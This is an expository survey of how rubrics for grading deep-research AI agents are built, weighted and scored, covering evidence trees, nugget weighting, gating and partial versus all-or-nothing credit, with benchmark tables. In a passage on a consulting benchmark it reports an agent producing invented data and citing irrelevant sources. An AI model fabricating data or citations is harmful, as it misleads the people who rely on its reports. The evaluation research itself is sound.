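In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to make model-written criteria more reliable by tying them to documents. They needed thousands of rubrics as rewards for training an agent, too many for experts to write. They have a model collect evidence first and write the question last, instead of giving it a question and asking what a good answer should include.

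The model starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and divides it into narrower questions. For example, it might go from desalination to energy use, then to the energy needed per cubic metre of water. It retrieves documents for each question and keeps the question only if some of them help answer it. It can go three levels below the starting topic, with up to six branches at the first level and fewer further down. Zhu and colleagues call the result an evidence tree. An average tree has about 54 questions, 39 of which are at the ends of branches.

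The model then works back up the tree, combining about five of the end points into one research question and writing roughly seven criteria as it goes. About 58% of the criteria are factual and come with the passages that support them. The others check reasoning, such as whether the report compares two methods. Because the question and the criteria come from the same evidence, the criteria shouldn't require anything the question doesn't ask for.

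A second model, GPT-5.1, checked the evidence, the match between question and rubric, and the wording of each criterion. It revised 91.5% of the examples, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged. The remaining 9,064 examples cost $180 in model fees, or about two cents each. An agent trained on the unrevised rubrics still averaged 65.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 67.1 for one trained on the revised rubrics. Agents trained on rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone averaged 64.8, and those trained on rubrics written from the question and some search results averaged 63.3.

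Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly by changing three to five facts, such as names or dates, in a copy of each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs with the evidence-tree rubric, compared with 86.8% with a rubric written from the question and search results. The reports came from an agent trained on evidence-tree rubrics, so they may have contained more of the facts that those rubrics check.

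Documents make it harder for the model to invent facts, but the model still chooses which facts matter, and it can choose only from what the collection contains. The copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2018, so no criterion based on it could cover ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues warn that their tasks reflect the contents of these collections and may not match what users want to know. Reviewing the questions can help. *DRBench Pro*, for example, has a review criterion for whether a question is worth a research report.

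### Many reports on the same kind of question

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for what experts have in common. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports that 64 institutions published between January and September 2026, and sorted them into 99 research types. Each type combines an industry with a kind of question, such as how oil and gas producers operate and create value. A typical type has 30 reports, mostly about different companies or events.

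A language model breaks each report into the questions it answers. It then matches similar questions across reports of the same type, and a second model checks the matches. A question usually needs support from at least three reports to be kept. For each question, the model uses the relevant passages to work out what an answer must provide, leaving out company names and dates. It then divides these requirements into yes-or-no criteria. The 99 report types have 921 questions and 8,160 criteria in total.

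One question about oil and gas producers is which verifiable strengths a company has over its competitors, and whether those strengths can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports on these producers address it. The rubric's nine criteria for this question cover strengths backed by figures, a comparison with named competitors on the same measures, and the conditions that could preserve or erode the advantage. A comparison with the industry average doesn't count. The rubric doesn't specify which strengths the agent should find, so it can apply to any oil and gas producer.

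However, an answer can meet all nine criteria and still be wrong. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a comparison that has the required figures but uses unsuitable competitors. Their score measures only whether the analysis is present, and they keep correctness separate. They also treat what experts often do as a guide to what matters, and their method needs many reports of the same kind. Financial analysts produce many such reports, but few people have published estimates of how many people pay for ChatGPT. The matching is also imperfect. The first author, a finance graduate student, checked 297 matches and found 78% faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% wrong.

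### How much depends on the choice of report?

Wang and colleagues used this collection to test what happens when a rubric relies on a single report. Ten agents had each completed the same 98 tasks, and a judge model had marked their answers against the full rubrics. The researchers kept the answers and verdicts fixed and recalculated the scores using only the questions that selected expert reports addressed.

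A single expert report covers about half of the rubric questions for its type. The median across types is 54%, and the average for individual types ranges from 14% to 83%. Longer reports cover more, but the longest third still cover only 63%. Each report also helped determine which questions were in the rubric, which could inflate its coverage, but removing that influence only lowers the median to 53%.

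Each task was based on one of the expert reports. When Wang and colleagues counted only the questions in that report, the average score rose by 10.5 points out of 100. That increase is about as large as the gap between the best and worst agents, which scored 59.5 and 49.4 on the full rubrics.

The shorter rubric explains little of the increase, because random sets of the same number of questions raised scores by only 1.2 points. Agents also do better on questions that most experts address, which make up 71% of the questions from the source reports but 55% of the full set. Random sets with the same mix raised scores by 5.6 points. The remaining 4.9 points probably arose because each request was based on the topic of its source report, which led agents towards the analyses in that report.

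Those last few points have two possible interpretations. A rubric from one report may score agents too generously because it omits analyses that professionals would expect, or the full rubric may penalize agents for omitting analyses that the request didn't call for. The experiment can't settle this because it measures how much scores depend on the choice of report, not which criteria best suit the request.

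The ranking changed as well. Kendall's tau between the full ranking and the ranking from source reports was 0.60, so about nine of the 45 pairs of agents swapped order. Random sets of the same size gave 0.81, and random sets with the same mix of questions averaged 0.74. However, one in twenty of those gave 0.56 or less, so 0.60 is low but not extraordinary. Small changes in score can also reorder these agents, because the third and seventh were only 1.5 points apart.

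Wang and colleagues then drew one, three or ten reports at random for each type and kept the questions that any of them addressed.

| Reports per type | Questions covered | Average tau with the full ranking | Draws in which the top agent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0% |

Three reports were enough to identify the top agent, and ten reproduced most of the ranking. These figures measure agreement with the full set of questions, which may itself be incomplete, and they may not hold outside Chinese finance.

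The experiment used a selection of existing questions, so it didn't test a new rubric built from one report, as in *DeepResearch Bench II*. But if a professional report covers only about half of the questions usual for its type, a second expert's report might also score well below full marks on that benchmark.

### What makes a good criterion?

Developers generally agree that a criterion should check one thing, whichever source they use. If a criterion requires an answer to name ChatGPT's paid tiers and give a subscriber total for each, a grader won't know how to score an answer that names the tiers but gives no totals. Li and colleagues split such criteria until each one checks a single fact or inference.

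Criteria should be worded so that different graders reach the same verdict. "Gives a reasonable estimate" leaves each grader to decide what is reasonable, and specifying an accepted range avoids this. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to criteria improved agreement between judge models and people.

Criteria shouldn't overlap, or an agent will lose marks twice for the same omission. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), someone with more than 15 years in management consulting reviewed the broad criteria to make sure they covered everything important without repeating one another. The review also kept the human graders from making the same judgement more than once.

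It's harder to leave room for good answers that the writer didn't foresee, because this conflicts with Li and colleagues' rule that a criterion should contain the answer. For example, a grader can easily check a criterion that requires the answer to say that ChatGPT had 3.9 million American Plus subscribers in March 2024, but an agent that found a better figure would fail it. If the criterion requires only "a figure for American subscribers", an agent can make one up and still pass.

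One compromise is to require a figure for a stated month and a cited page that supports it. This allows for sources the writer never saw, but the grader has to open the page, and the page itself may be wrong. The writer can also fix the expected value where the fact is settled and ask only for evidence and reasoning where informed people could disagree.

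## How are criteria weighted, and what do the weights change?

Evaluators had to decide how much each criterion should count long before language models could search the web. In the 2000s, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested systems on questions with no single short answer, such as "Who is Aaron Copland?" An assessor listed the relevant facts, called nuggets, and labelled each one "vital" if a good answer had to contain it, or "okay" if it was worthwhile but not essential.

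For example, the answer key for AARP, an American organisation for older people, had nine nuggets. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, list four of them as vital, including the number of members and the minimum age of 50. That volunteers do most of the work was only okay. TREC's formula for 2004 and 2005 was:

recall = vital nuggets returned / vital nuggets in the key

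allowance = 100 × (vital + okay nuggets returned)

precision = 1 if the answer has fewer characters than the allowance, otherwise allowance / characters

score = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The last line is a version of F1 that favours recall. An 800-character answer with two of AARP's vital nuggets and three okay ones has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 500/800, so it scores 0.51. An answer with all five okay nuggets and no vital ones scores 0, because okay nuggets only help by allowing a longer answer.

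As a result, scores could depend on one or two labels. The only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter was that the first ones dated from 1974, so a system that left this out scored zero regardless of what else it found. The median score was zero on 44 of the 75 questions in 2005.

### Weights from several people's opinions

In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau proposed finer weights for judging summaries. Their Pyramid method is based on the idea that no single summary is best. Several people summarise the same documents, and a fact's weight is the number of their summaries that contain it.

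Lin and Demner-Fushman adapted this to nuggets without asking anyone to write more answers. They had nine more people label the existing nuggets, and weighted each nugget by the number of people who called it vital. Recall is then the total weight of the nuggets returned divided by the total weight of all nuggets.

TREC tried these weights in 2006. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) lists the labels for six nuggets about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. Eight people produced nine sets of labels, because the assessor who wrote the nuggets labelled them twice.

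| Nugget | Assessor's original label | "Vital" labels out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| The wedding was in St George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | 6 |
| The Queen gave the couple their titles | okay | 4 |
| The couple had a long courtship | vital | 3 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | okay | 3 |
| All the marriages of Edward's siblings ended in divorce | okay | 2 |
| Edward had a photo altered to make William look more cheerful | okay | 0 |

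If these six were the whole key, an answer that included only the titles and the Queen's delight would have a recall of 0 under the original labels and (4 + 3)/18, or 0.39, under the new weights. The assessor also labeled the courtship differently the second time, so one person's view of what is vital can change.

The new weights made little difference to systems' average scores, which had a correlation of 0.987 with the old ones. On single questions, the correlation was 0.870. With the new weights, 617 of 1,711 pairs of systems had statistically significant differences, up from 557. The labelling took each assessor only a couple of hours.

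Dang and Lin acknowledge that these weights describe an average user who may not resemble any real user. They also tried scoring each answer against one person's labels at a time and averaging the scores, which gave almost the same results. This suggests that the benefit comes more from consulting several people than from the formula for combining their opinions. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) has since revived the nugget method with language models, which can draft the nuggets and check whether answers contain them.

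### Numbers from −5 to 5

In most research rubrics, the people who write the criteria also choose the weights. ResearcherBench, a benchmark for AI research questions, uses weights from 1 for a nice-to-have point to 3 for a core finding. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues allow weights from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and an answer that fails one is fundamentally flawed. Those weighted 1 to 3 are optional. Negative weights are for faults, and −4 or −5 marks an error severe enough to invalidate the reasoning or make the answer harmful.

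The judge model gives each criterion a credit of 1, 0.5 or 0. For a negative criterion, a credit of 1 means that the answer has the fault. The score is:

score = sum of (weight × credit) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric for the ChatGPT question gives a weight of 5 to a well-supported subscriber total. Three other criteria, each with a weight of 1, cover the month, the prices and whether the total includes company seats. Answer A gives only the total, and Answer B gives only the three details.

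| | Weighted score | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5/8 = 0.625 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Answer B | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The weights reverse the order, and most users would probably agree that A is more useful. Suppose the rubric also gives a weight of −4 to citing a source that doesn't exist. If A does this, its score falls to (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125, below B's.

If the same rule were a positive criterion, "cites only real sources", with a weight of 4, a blank answer would earn 4 of the 12 available points because it cites no false sources. With a negative weight, an agent earns no points for avoiding errors it had no opportunity to make.

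Negative weights can also push a score below zero. If B cited the false source, it would get (3 − 4)/8, or −0.125. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, raises any such score to 0. This keeps scores between 0 and 1, but B then ties with a blank answer. If a rubric has only penalties, *Autorubric* starts at 1 and subtracts the share of the total penalty weight that the answer incurs.

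Under Sharma and colleagues' formula, an answer can fail a mandatory criterion and still score high. In a rubric with one mandatory criterion of weight 5 and 25 optional ones of weight 2, an answer that fails only the mandatory one scores 50/55, or 0.91. Sharma and colleagues note that a score of 60% might reflect dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish, so they also report mandatory and optional failures separately. In their tests, most failures on implicit requirements were on optional criteria, while mandatory criteria accounted for more of the failures on explicit requirements and synthesis.

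Evaluators can also infer weights from overall marks. Rao and Callison-Burch had yes-or-no verdicts and total marks for 1,240 students' chemistry answers, but no weights. They used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the totals, and most were close to whole numbers. This worked well because the teaching assistants seem to have followed a points scheme. Experts who give a research report a general mark out of ten would be less consistent.

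### Hidden weights

In a rubric without explicit weights, topics with more criteria count for more. FutureSearch's ChatGPT rubric, for example, has one criterion about the paid tiers, nine about Plus and four about Enterprise.

A hierarchy lets the evaluators set each topic's share directly. Suppose they gave the tiers 10% of the score, Plus 75% and Enterprise 15%, and averaged the criteria within each topic. An agent that missed only the Enterprise criteria would score 0.85 instead of 0.71 (10/14), and one that missed only the Plus criteria would score 0.25 instead of 0.36. Splitting an Enterprise criterion in two would no longer change Enterprise's share of the score.

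*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger hierarchy to test whether agents can replicate AI research. Each of its 20 rubrics is a tree that divides a paper's core contributions into smaller requirements. Together, the trees end in 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, which check whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran and whether the results match the paper's. Each higher requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

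A criterion's share of the total score is the product of the shares along its branch. If a contribution has 40% of the weight, an experiment has half of that, and the experiment has five equally weighted criteria, each criterion counts for 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4% of the total. The weights reflect how important a requirement is, not how hard it is to meet. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

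Starace and colleagues average the 20 papers' scores equally, so each paper counts for 5% however many requirements its rubric has. The longest rubric has 2,551 requirements at all levels, about 23% of the total, and the shortest has 94.

A hierarchy doesn't guarantee sensible weights. If the three topics in the ChatGPT rubric counted equally, the single criterion about tiers would be worth as much as all nine criteria about Plus combined. The evaluator still has to check that each group's weight is appropriate.

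*RubricAtlas*, Wang and colleagues' set of rubrics for Chinese financial research, averages the criterion scores for each required result, then averages those results for each analytical question. Questions that most expert reports address have a weight of 10, and less common ones, chosen for their analytical depth, have a weight of 20. A typical rubric has about five common questions and four deeper ones, so the deeper ones account for roughly 60% of the score.

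This is almost the opposite of the Pyramid method, which gives the most weight to what most people include. Both can make sense, because omitting a fact that most experts mention is probably a serious failure, but an analysis that few experts attempt may be a better sign of skill. Wang and colleagues call their weights a design choice and note that a question's frequency doesn't measure its importance. They fixed the weights before seeing the agents' results, so they couldn't choose weights to favour a particular agent. They did not compare their hierarchy with a flat list.

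### Weights that a model chooses for each task

One set of weights may not suit every task. Someone choosing a medical treatment may care most about completeness, while someone asking for a forecast may care more about the analysis. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called RACE, in which a judge model chooses the weights for each task.

The model divides the weight among comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability several times, and RACE averages the results. The model then writes criteria for each quality, with weights that add up to 1 within that quality. If insight has 40% of the total weight and one of its criteria has a weight of 0.25, that criterion counts for 10% of the total.

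The judge scores the agent's report and a reference report on every criterion. The reference comes from Google's research agent, Gemini Deep Research. After calculating a weighted total for each report, RACE combines them:

final score = agent's total / (agent's total + reference's total)

A report as good as the reference gets 0.5. If the agent's total is 7.2 and the reference's is 8, the final score is 7.2/15.2, or 0.47.

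Du and colleagues tested whether the weights improve RACE's agreement with human experts. Three experts per task rated reports by four agents on 50 Chinese tasks. The researchers then compared reports in pairs and counted how often RACE gave the higher score to the report the experts preferred.

| Version of RACE | Agreement with experts on pairs |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.3% |
| Without either set of weights | 71.1% |
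| With the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| Without a reference report | 66.6% |

Four agents make six pairs per task, so three experts and 50 tasks would give 900 comparisons. On that count, removing all the weights changed the result of two of them. The reference report and the task-specific criteria mattered more. Weights could still matter in other cases, because the model may have chosen weights that were close to equal or didn't match the experts' priorities.

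### When do weights change a ranking?

Weights can change a ranking only if the agents have different strengths. Suppose a rubric has two parts. Agent X leads by *a* points on one and agent Y leads by *b* points on the other. X comes out ahead if the part it is better at has more than this share of the weight:

share needed = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In Wang and colleagues' results, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scores 1.8 points higher than Mimo-V2.6-Flash on common questions but 4.0 points lower on the deeper ones. Doubao would therefore have the higher overall score only if common questions carried more than about 69% of the weight (4.0/5.8). Doubao ranks second of the ten agents on common questions alone but seventh under the main weights, which give those questions less than half of the total.

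Wang and colleagues recalculated the ranking under several other weights, keeping the judge's verdicts the same.

| Weights | Kendall's tau with the main ranking | Pairs that change order (of 45) | Top agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and deeper questions equal | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Deeper questions count three times as much | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Less frequent questions count more | 0.91 | 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
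| Deeper questions only | 0.87 | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| More frequent questions count more | 0.78 | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Common questions count twice as much | 0.73 | 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Common questions only | 0.60 | 9 | GLM-5.3 |

Claude's first place is stable because of its lead on deeper questions. GLM leads Claude by only 0.3 points on common questions and trails it by 3.1 on deeper ones, so common questions would need more than about 91% of the weight for GLM to overtake Claude. Most of the reordering is among agents with similar scores. The bottom three agents trail the other seven on both kinds of question, so they stay in the bottom three however the weight is divided.

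The rankings in *DeepResearch Bench* are similarly hard to change by reweighting. Perplexity Deep Research has a higher average than Grok Deeper Search on all four qualities, so no single set of weights applied to these averages can put Grok ahead. OpenAI Deep Research beats Gemini only on instruction following, by 0.09 points, and that quality would need about 95% of the weight to put OpenAI first.

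Weights also matter less when answers that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, experts scored 210 responses from 0 to 3 on five criteria. The correlations between pairs of criteria averaged about 0.60. The lowest was 0.45, between accurate data and good formatting, and the highest was 0.74, between accurate data and correct execution of calculations and other operations.

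A simplified calculation shows how much this limits the effect of weights. If *n* criteria have equally spread scores and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the correlation between the weighted total and the plain average is:

correlation = Σ*w* × √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / √(*n* × [(1 − *ρ*)Σ*w*² + *ρ*(Σ*w*)²])

Here Σ*w* is the sum of the weights and Σ*w*² is the sum of their squares. With five criteria and a *ρ* of 0.60, if one criterion has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1, the weighted and unweighted scores still have a correlation of 0.96. If the criteria were unrelated, it would be 0.75. Longer rubrics are also less sensitive to weighting. With 25 criteria, five at each weight from 1 to 5, the correlation is 0.90 even if the criteria are unrelated, and 0.99 if *ρ* is 0.2.

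High correlations between criteria can also be a sign that the same quality is being counted more than once, which gives it extra weight. If an agent invents its data, its calculations will probably be wrong too, and it loses marks under two of the consulting benchmark's five criteria. By the benchmark's own estimate, the five criteria measure two or three underlying qualities, so weighting the criteria equally doesn't give those qualities equal weight.

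The benchmark's overall score gives half of the weight to the five criteria and half to a set of yes-or-no checks for each task. OpenAI's o3 averages higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both halves, and Gemini averages higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on both. Four alternative sets of weights changed no agent's score by more than 1.5 points out of 100 and left the order unchanged. Scores depend much more on the rule that a response gets zero overall if it scores 0 on any of the five criteria. Without that rule, Claude's average would rise from 38.5 to 50.2.

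## How much credit should an answer get when some of the facts are missing?

After a grader decides which criteria an answer meets, the evaluator needs a rule for turning those verdicts into a score. The strictest rule is all-or-nothing, which gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion. A more lenient rule scores the answer by the share of criteria it meets. A tree with gating criteria falls between the two. It allows credit for separate parts of the task, but an answer that fails a gating criterion gets zero for the whole part that contains it.

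Suppose a user asks for five pieces of furniture within a total budget. For each piece, the grader checks that it is the right type, that it is the right size, that it is in stock, and that the answer links to a page confirming these details. With the budget, that makes 21 criteria. An agent stays within the budget, but one of its pieces is too wide and another is out of stock.

The answer meets 19 of the 21 criteria, so its share of criteria met is 0.90 and its all-or-nothing score is 0. Suppose the evaluator uses gating criteria, so that going over budget fails the whole task and failing any of the four checks on a piece fails that piece. The gated score is then 0.6, because three of the five pieces pass every check. If the agent had also gone over budget, the share would be 18/21, or 0.86, the gated score would drop to 0, and the all-or-nothing score would stay at 0.

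### How gating works

The furniture task is adapted from an example in *Mind2Web 2*, where the rubric for each task is a tree. The ends of the branches are yes-or-no checks, which score 1 or 0. Each part higher up gets its score from the items directly below it, which can be checks or smaller parts. The evaluator labels every item either "critical", which makes it a gating criterion, or "non-critical", and the rule is:

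- If any critical item scores less than 1, the part above it scores 0.
- If all critical items score 1 and there are also non-critical items, the part scores the average of the non-critical ones.
- If all the items are critical and all score 1, the part scores 1.

In symbols, let *s* be the score, and let *K* and *N* be the critical and non-critical items directly below a part *v*:

*s*(*v*) = 0, if *s*(*u*) < 1 for any *u* in *K*

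*s*(*v*) = (sum of *s*(*u*) for all *u* in *N*) / (number of items in *N*), if every *u* in *K* has *s*(*u*) = 1 and *N* is not empty

*s*(*v*) = 1, otherwise

Scores are calculated from the bottom of the tree up. Each piece of furniture has only critical checks below it, so it scores 1 if it passes all four and 0 if it fails any. The five pieces are non-critical, so the task score is their average, (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5. The budget is critical, so exceeding it reduces the task score to 0, but meeting it adds nothing to the average. An agent therefore gets no credit for staying within budget when none of its furniture is suitable.

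If a critical item scores less than 1, the item above it in the rubric tree scores 0. For example, if a critical item contains five non-critical items and the answer gets four of them right, the critical item scores 0.8 and the item above it scores 0. An evaluator who marks an item high in the tree as critical can therefore cancel partial credit that the rubric allows further down.

Evaluators can also mark a part as sequential, so that if one item fails, all the later ones fail too. For example, a task might ask for a certain paper and then for its first author's email address. An agent that finds the wrong paper gets nothing for the address, even if the address belongs to that paper's first author. An agent that finds the right paper but the wrong address keeps its credit for the paper, as long as the address isn't critical. A critical failure also cancels credit for what the agent got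 right earlier.

Gating reduces the work of grading because the judge model can skip any check that no longer affects the score. If the furniture is over budget, the judge doesn't need to open the product pages. But then the developer won't learn whether the furniture was otherwise suitable. *Mind2Web 2* skips these checks by default, but ran all of them when comparing the judge with a person.

With gates, the score depends on where the failures occur as well as how many there are.

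| What goes wrong | Share of criteria | Gated score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece fails two checks | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two pieces fail one check each | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| One piece is missing | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All five pieces fail one check each | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the budget fails | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

An answer with no links would fail one check on every piece, so it would score 0.76 by the share of criteria and 0 from the tree. The share of criteria also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task. If each piece of furniture were a single criterion, the answer with two bad pieces would meet four of six. Its share would fall from 0.90 to 0.67, while its gated score would stay at 0.6.

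A grader can also withhold credit for whatever depends on a failed criterion without withholding credit for the whole part. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for 300 web tasks, such as writing a file or booking a flight. Each criterion can have prerequisites, and an agent that fails any of them automatically fails that criterion too. The partial score is the share of criteria passed. This resembles the dependency-aware checklist in *Mr.LHDR*.

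### How far apart are the scores?

The table gives all of *Mind2Web 2*'s 2025 results. A completed task scores 1, so a system's average score on the tasks it didn't complete is (partial score − share completed) / (1 − share completed).

| | Average gated score | Tasks fully completed | Average on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 54% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 28% | 0.36 |
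| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 27% | 0.34 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 18% | 0.33 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 15% | 0.32 |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 18% | 0.27 |
| Claude Research | 0.32 | 10% | 0.24 |
| Perplexity Pro Search | 0.28 | 8% | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 6% | 0.21 |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 0.26 | 11% | 0.17 |

With partial credit, OpenAI Deep Research scored 68% as high as people (0.54/0.79), but it completed tasks only 52% as often (28/54). This explains the paper's claim that the system reached "50–70% of human performance". The comparison is rough because people attempted only 30 of the tasks.

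These systems are now old. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *QUEST* that an open model with 35 billion parameters scored 30.7% on *Mind2Web 2*, and they describe it as surpassing OpenAI Deep Research. They must be comparing it with Deep Research's score of 28%, since Deep Research's partial score is well above 30.7%.

Allowing several attempts raises the all-or-nothing figure. OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview* defines a third measure, the percentage of tasks with a perfect score in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI Deep Research reached 40%, and Grok DeepSearch reached 36%, up from 18% on the all-or-nothing measure. People reached 83%, though the three attempts came from different people. A user gets this benefit only by running the agent three times and recognising which answer is right.

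Partial scores are still higher than completion rates on newer benchmarks. In the November 2026 results of Kerboua and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3% of tasks, with partial scores of 75.0% and 73.5%. Kimi 3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed fewer tasks than Claude (60.7%) but had a slightly higher partial score (73.8%). The five strongest agents had 633 failed runs in total, of which 375 earned some credit. There was less room for partial credit than in *Mind2Web 2*, which has an average of 34 checks per task, because tasks in the sample that people graded had only two or three criteria each.

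### A single zero in the consulting benchmark

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* puts a gate on the score as a whole. The relaxed score, without the gate, combines about 15 yes-or-no checks with the experts' five grades from 0 to 3:

relaxed score = 1/2 × percentage of checks passed + 1/2 × (average grade / 3) × 100

The strict score is calculated the same way, except that it is 0 if any of the five grades is 0. The benchmark reports both scores, so we can work out how many points the zeroed responses lost.

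| Agent | Strict score | Relaxed score | Responses with a zero grade (of 70) | Average relaxed score of those responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.4 | 61.5 | 7 | under 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | 57.2 | 21 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 29 | 28 |

The rule barely affects o3 because its seven zeroed responses got 0 on all five criteria and passed almost none of the checks, so they would have scored close to 0 anyway. Claude's 29 zeroed responses got 0 on only about two criteria each, so they lost more points. The rule accounts for about half of Claude's gap to o3, which is 22.9 points with the rule and 11.3 without it.

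Whether this rule is too harsh depends on what the zeros are for. Of Claude's 62 zeros, 22 were for data integrity, meaning the response contained invented or seriously wrong data. In one task about delivery riders in India, Claude cited an electronics datasheet and two programming questions from Stack Overflow. A client would have little use for good analysis of invented data. But the rule also applies to format, where Claude had 11 zeros and Gemini 16, and a client could often fix a badly formatted report.

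The rule also makes the score sensitive to a single grade. Suppose a response passes 80% of the checks and gets a 3 on four criteria and a 0 on the fifth. Its strict score is 0, but if the grader changes the fifth grade to a 1, the score rises to 83. A disagreement over that one grade could therefore move an agent's average over 70 tasks by more than a point. One specialist graded each response and a second reviewed the grades, but nobody independently regraded the responses.

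A separate acceptance test passes a response if it has no zero grades, an average grade of at least 2.5 and at least 80% of its checks right. o3 produced 11 acceptable responses out of 70, while Claude and Gemini produced 9 each. So o3's large lead on the strict score comes mostly from having fewer disastrous responses, and hardly at all from having more good ones. The paper recommends the continuous score for research and the acceptance test for deciding whether a system is ready for use.

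### The case for partial credit

Partial credit can show differences between systems that rarely complete a task. Suppose an agent has the same chance of passing each of the 21 furniture checks, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The average scores would be:

| Chance of passing each check | Share of criteria | Gated score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
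| 80% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Raising the share of criteria met from 70% to 80% almost doubles the gated score but would not show up in an all-or-nothing score on a benchmark of a hundred tasks. The all-or-nothing score is better at separating strong systems, because it rises by 47 points when the share of criteria met goes from 95% to 99%.

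An all-or-nothing score would have given all 18 agents zero on FutureSearch's 2024 question about ChatGPT subscribers. But partial credit doesn't always separate weak systems better. In *Mind2Web 2*, three of them tied at 0.26.

The simple calculation fails partly because failures tend to cluster in the same responses. In the consulting benchmark, Gemini passed an average of 58.2% of the checks. If the checks were independent, it would pass all 15 or so in about one response in 3,000. It actually passed them all in one response in seven, because many of its responses were either very good or almost complete failures. This clustering makes the partial and all-or-nothing scores closer than the table suggests.

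Developers who use scores to train agents have a stronger reason to give partial credit. In a common reinforcement learning method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt misses at least one criterion, an all-or-nothing rule gives them all 0, so none is reinforced. With partial credit, an attempt that found four pieces of furniture scores higher than one that found two. Xie and colleagues reuse *Mind2Web 2*'s rubric trees for this reason, arguing that a right-or-wrong reward makes it hard to tell which behaviour deserves credit.

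They also use the all-or-nothing rule at an earlier stage of training, when the agent learns by imitating successful attempts. For tasks whose requirements can be checked against evidence, they keep an attempt only if it gets full marks. Otherwise, the model tries again with the detailed verdicts as a hint. Being stricter makes sense here because the agent would also copy the mistakes in an imperfect example.

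### The case for all-or-nothing

A user often needs the whole task done. In one of Kerboua and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to email a customer. It wrote the right message but sent it to the wrong address, so it passed the criterion for the content even though the customer received nothing. Another agent collected all the details for a sales order but ran out of steps before saving it.

A research answer can be useful even when only part of it is correct. If a user asks for five pieces of furniture, three suitable ones are better than none. But if the answer presents the two unsuitable pieces as confidently as the others, the user must check all five, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. An all-or-nothing score measures how often every item is correct, and so how often the user could have skipped the checking.

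Counting a task as complete only if the agent passes every check makes the completion rate a better guide for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, but the rate depends heavily on the length of the rubric. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each check would complete 81% of tasks with four checks, 34% of tasks with 21, and 17% of tasks with 34. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* makes this point when comparing its results with those of a benchmark that has about four criteria per task. A low completion rate may therefore mean that the agent is unreliable or that the rubric has more checks.

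The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Even if a judge model wrongly failed only 1% of the checks that an answer really passed, a perfect answer to a task with 34 checks would keep its full mark about 71% of the time, assuming independent errors. The same errors would lower the share of criteria by only a point. (The developers of *Mind2Web 2* found that its judge was right about 99% of the time.)

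### When is part of an answer useful by itself?

*Mind2Web 2* tries to reconcile these arguments by setting a principle for designing each tree. An answer should get partial credit only for progress that "offers genuine utility" to the user. Finding one of five requested items is useful by itself, so the items are non-critical. The requirements for each item are critical, because an item that meets only three of four usually isn't useful. For example, a wardrobe of the right type that is in stock and has a working link is still no use if it doesn't fit in the room.

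This is better than giving credit for every criterion, because it ties the score to what the user wanted. The right tree therefore also depends on the task. Three good chairs may be nearly as useful as five if the user wants options to choose from, but useless if the user needs a matching set of five. The evaluator has to decide which case applies before seeing any answers, and the user's request may not make it clear.

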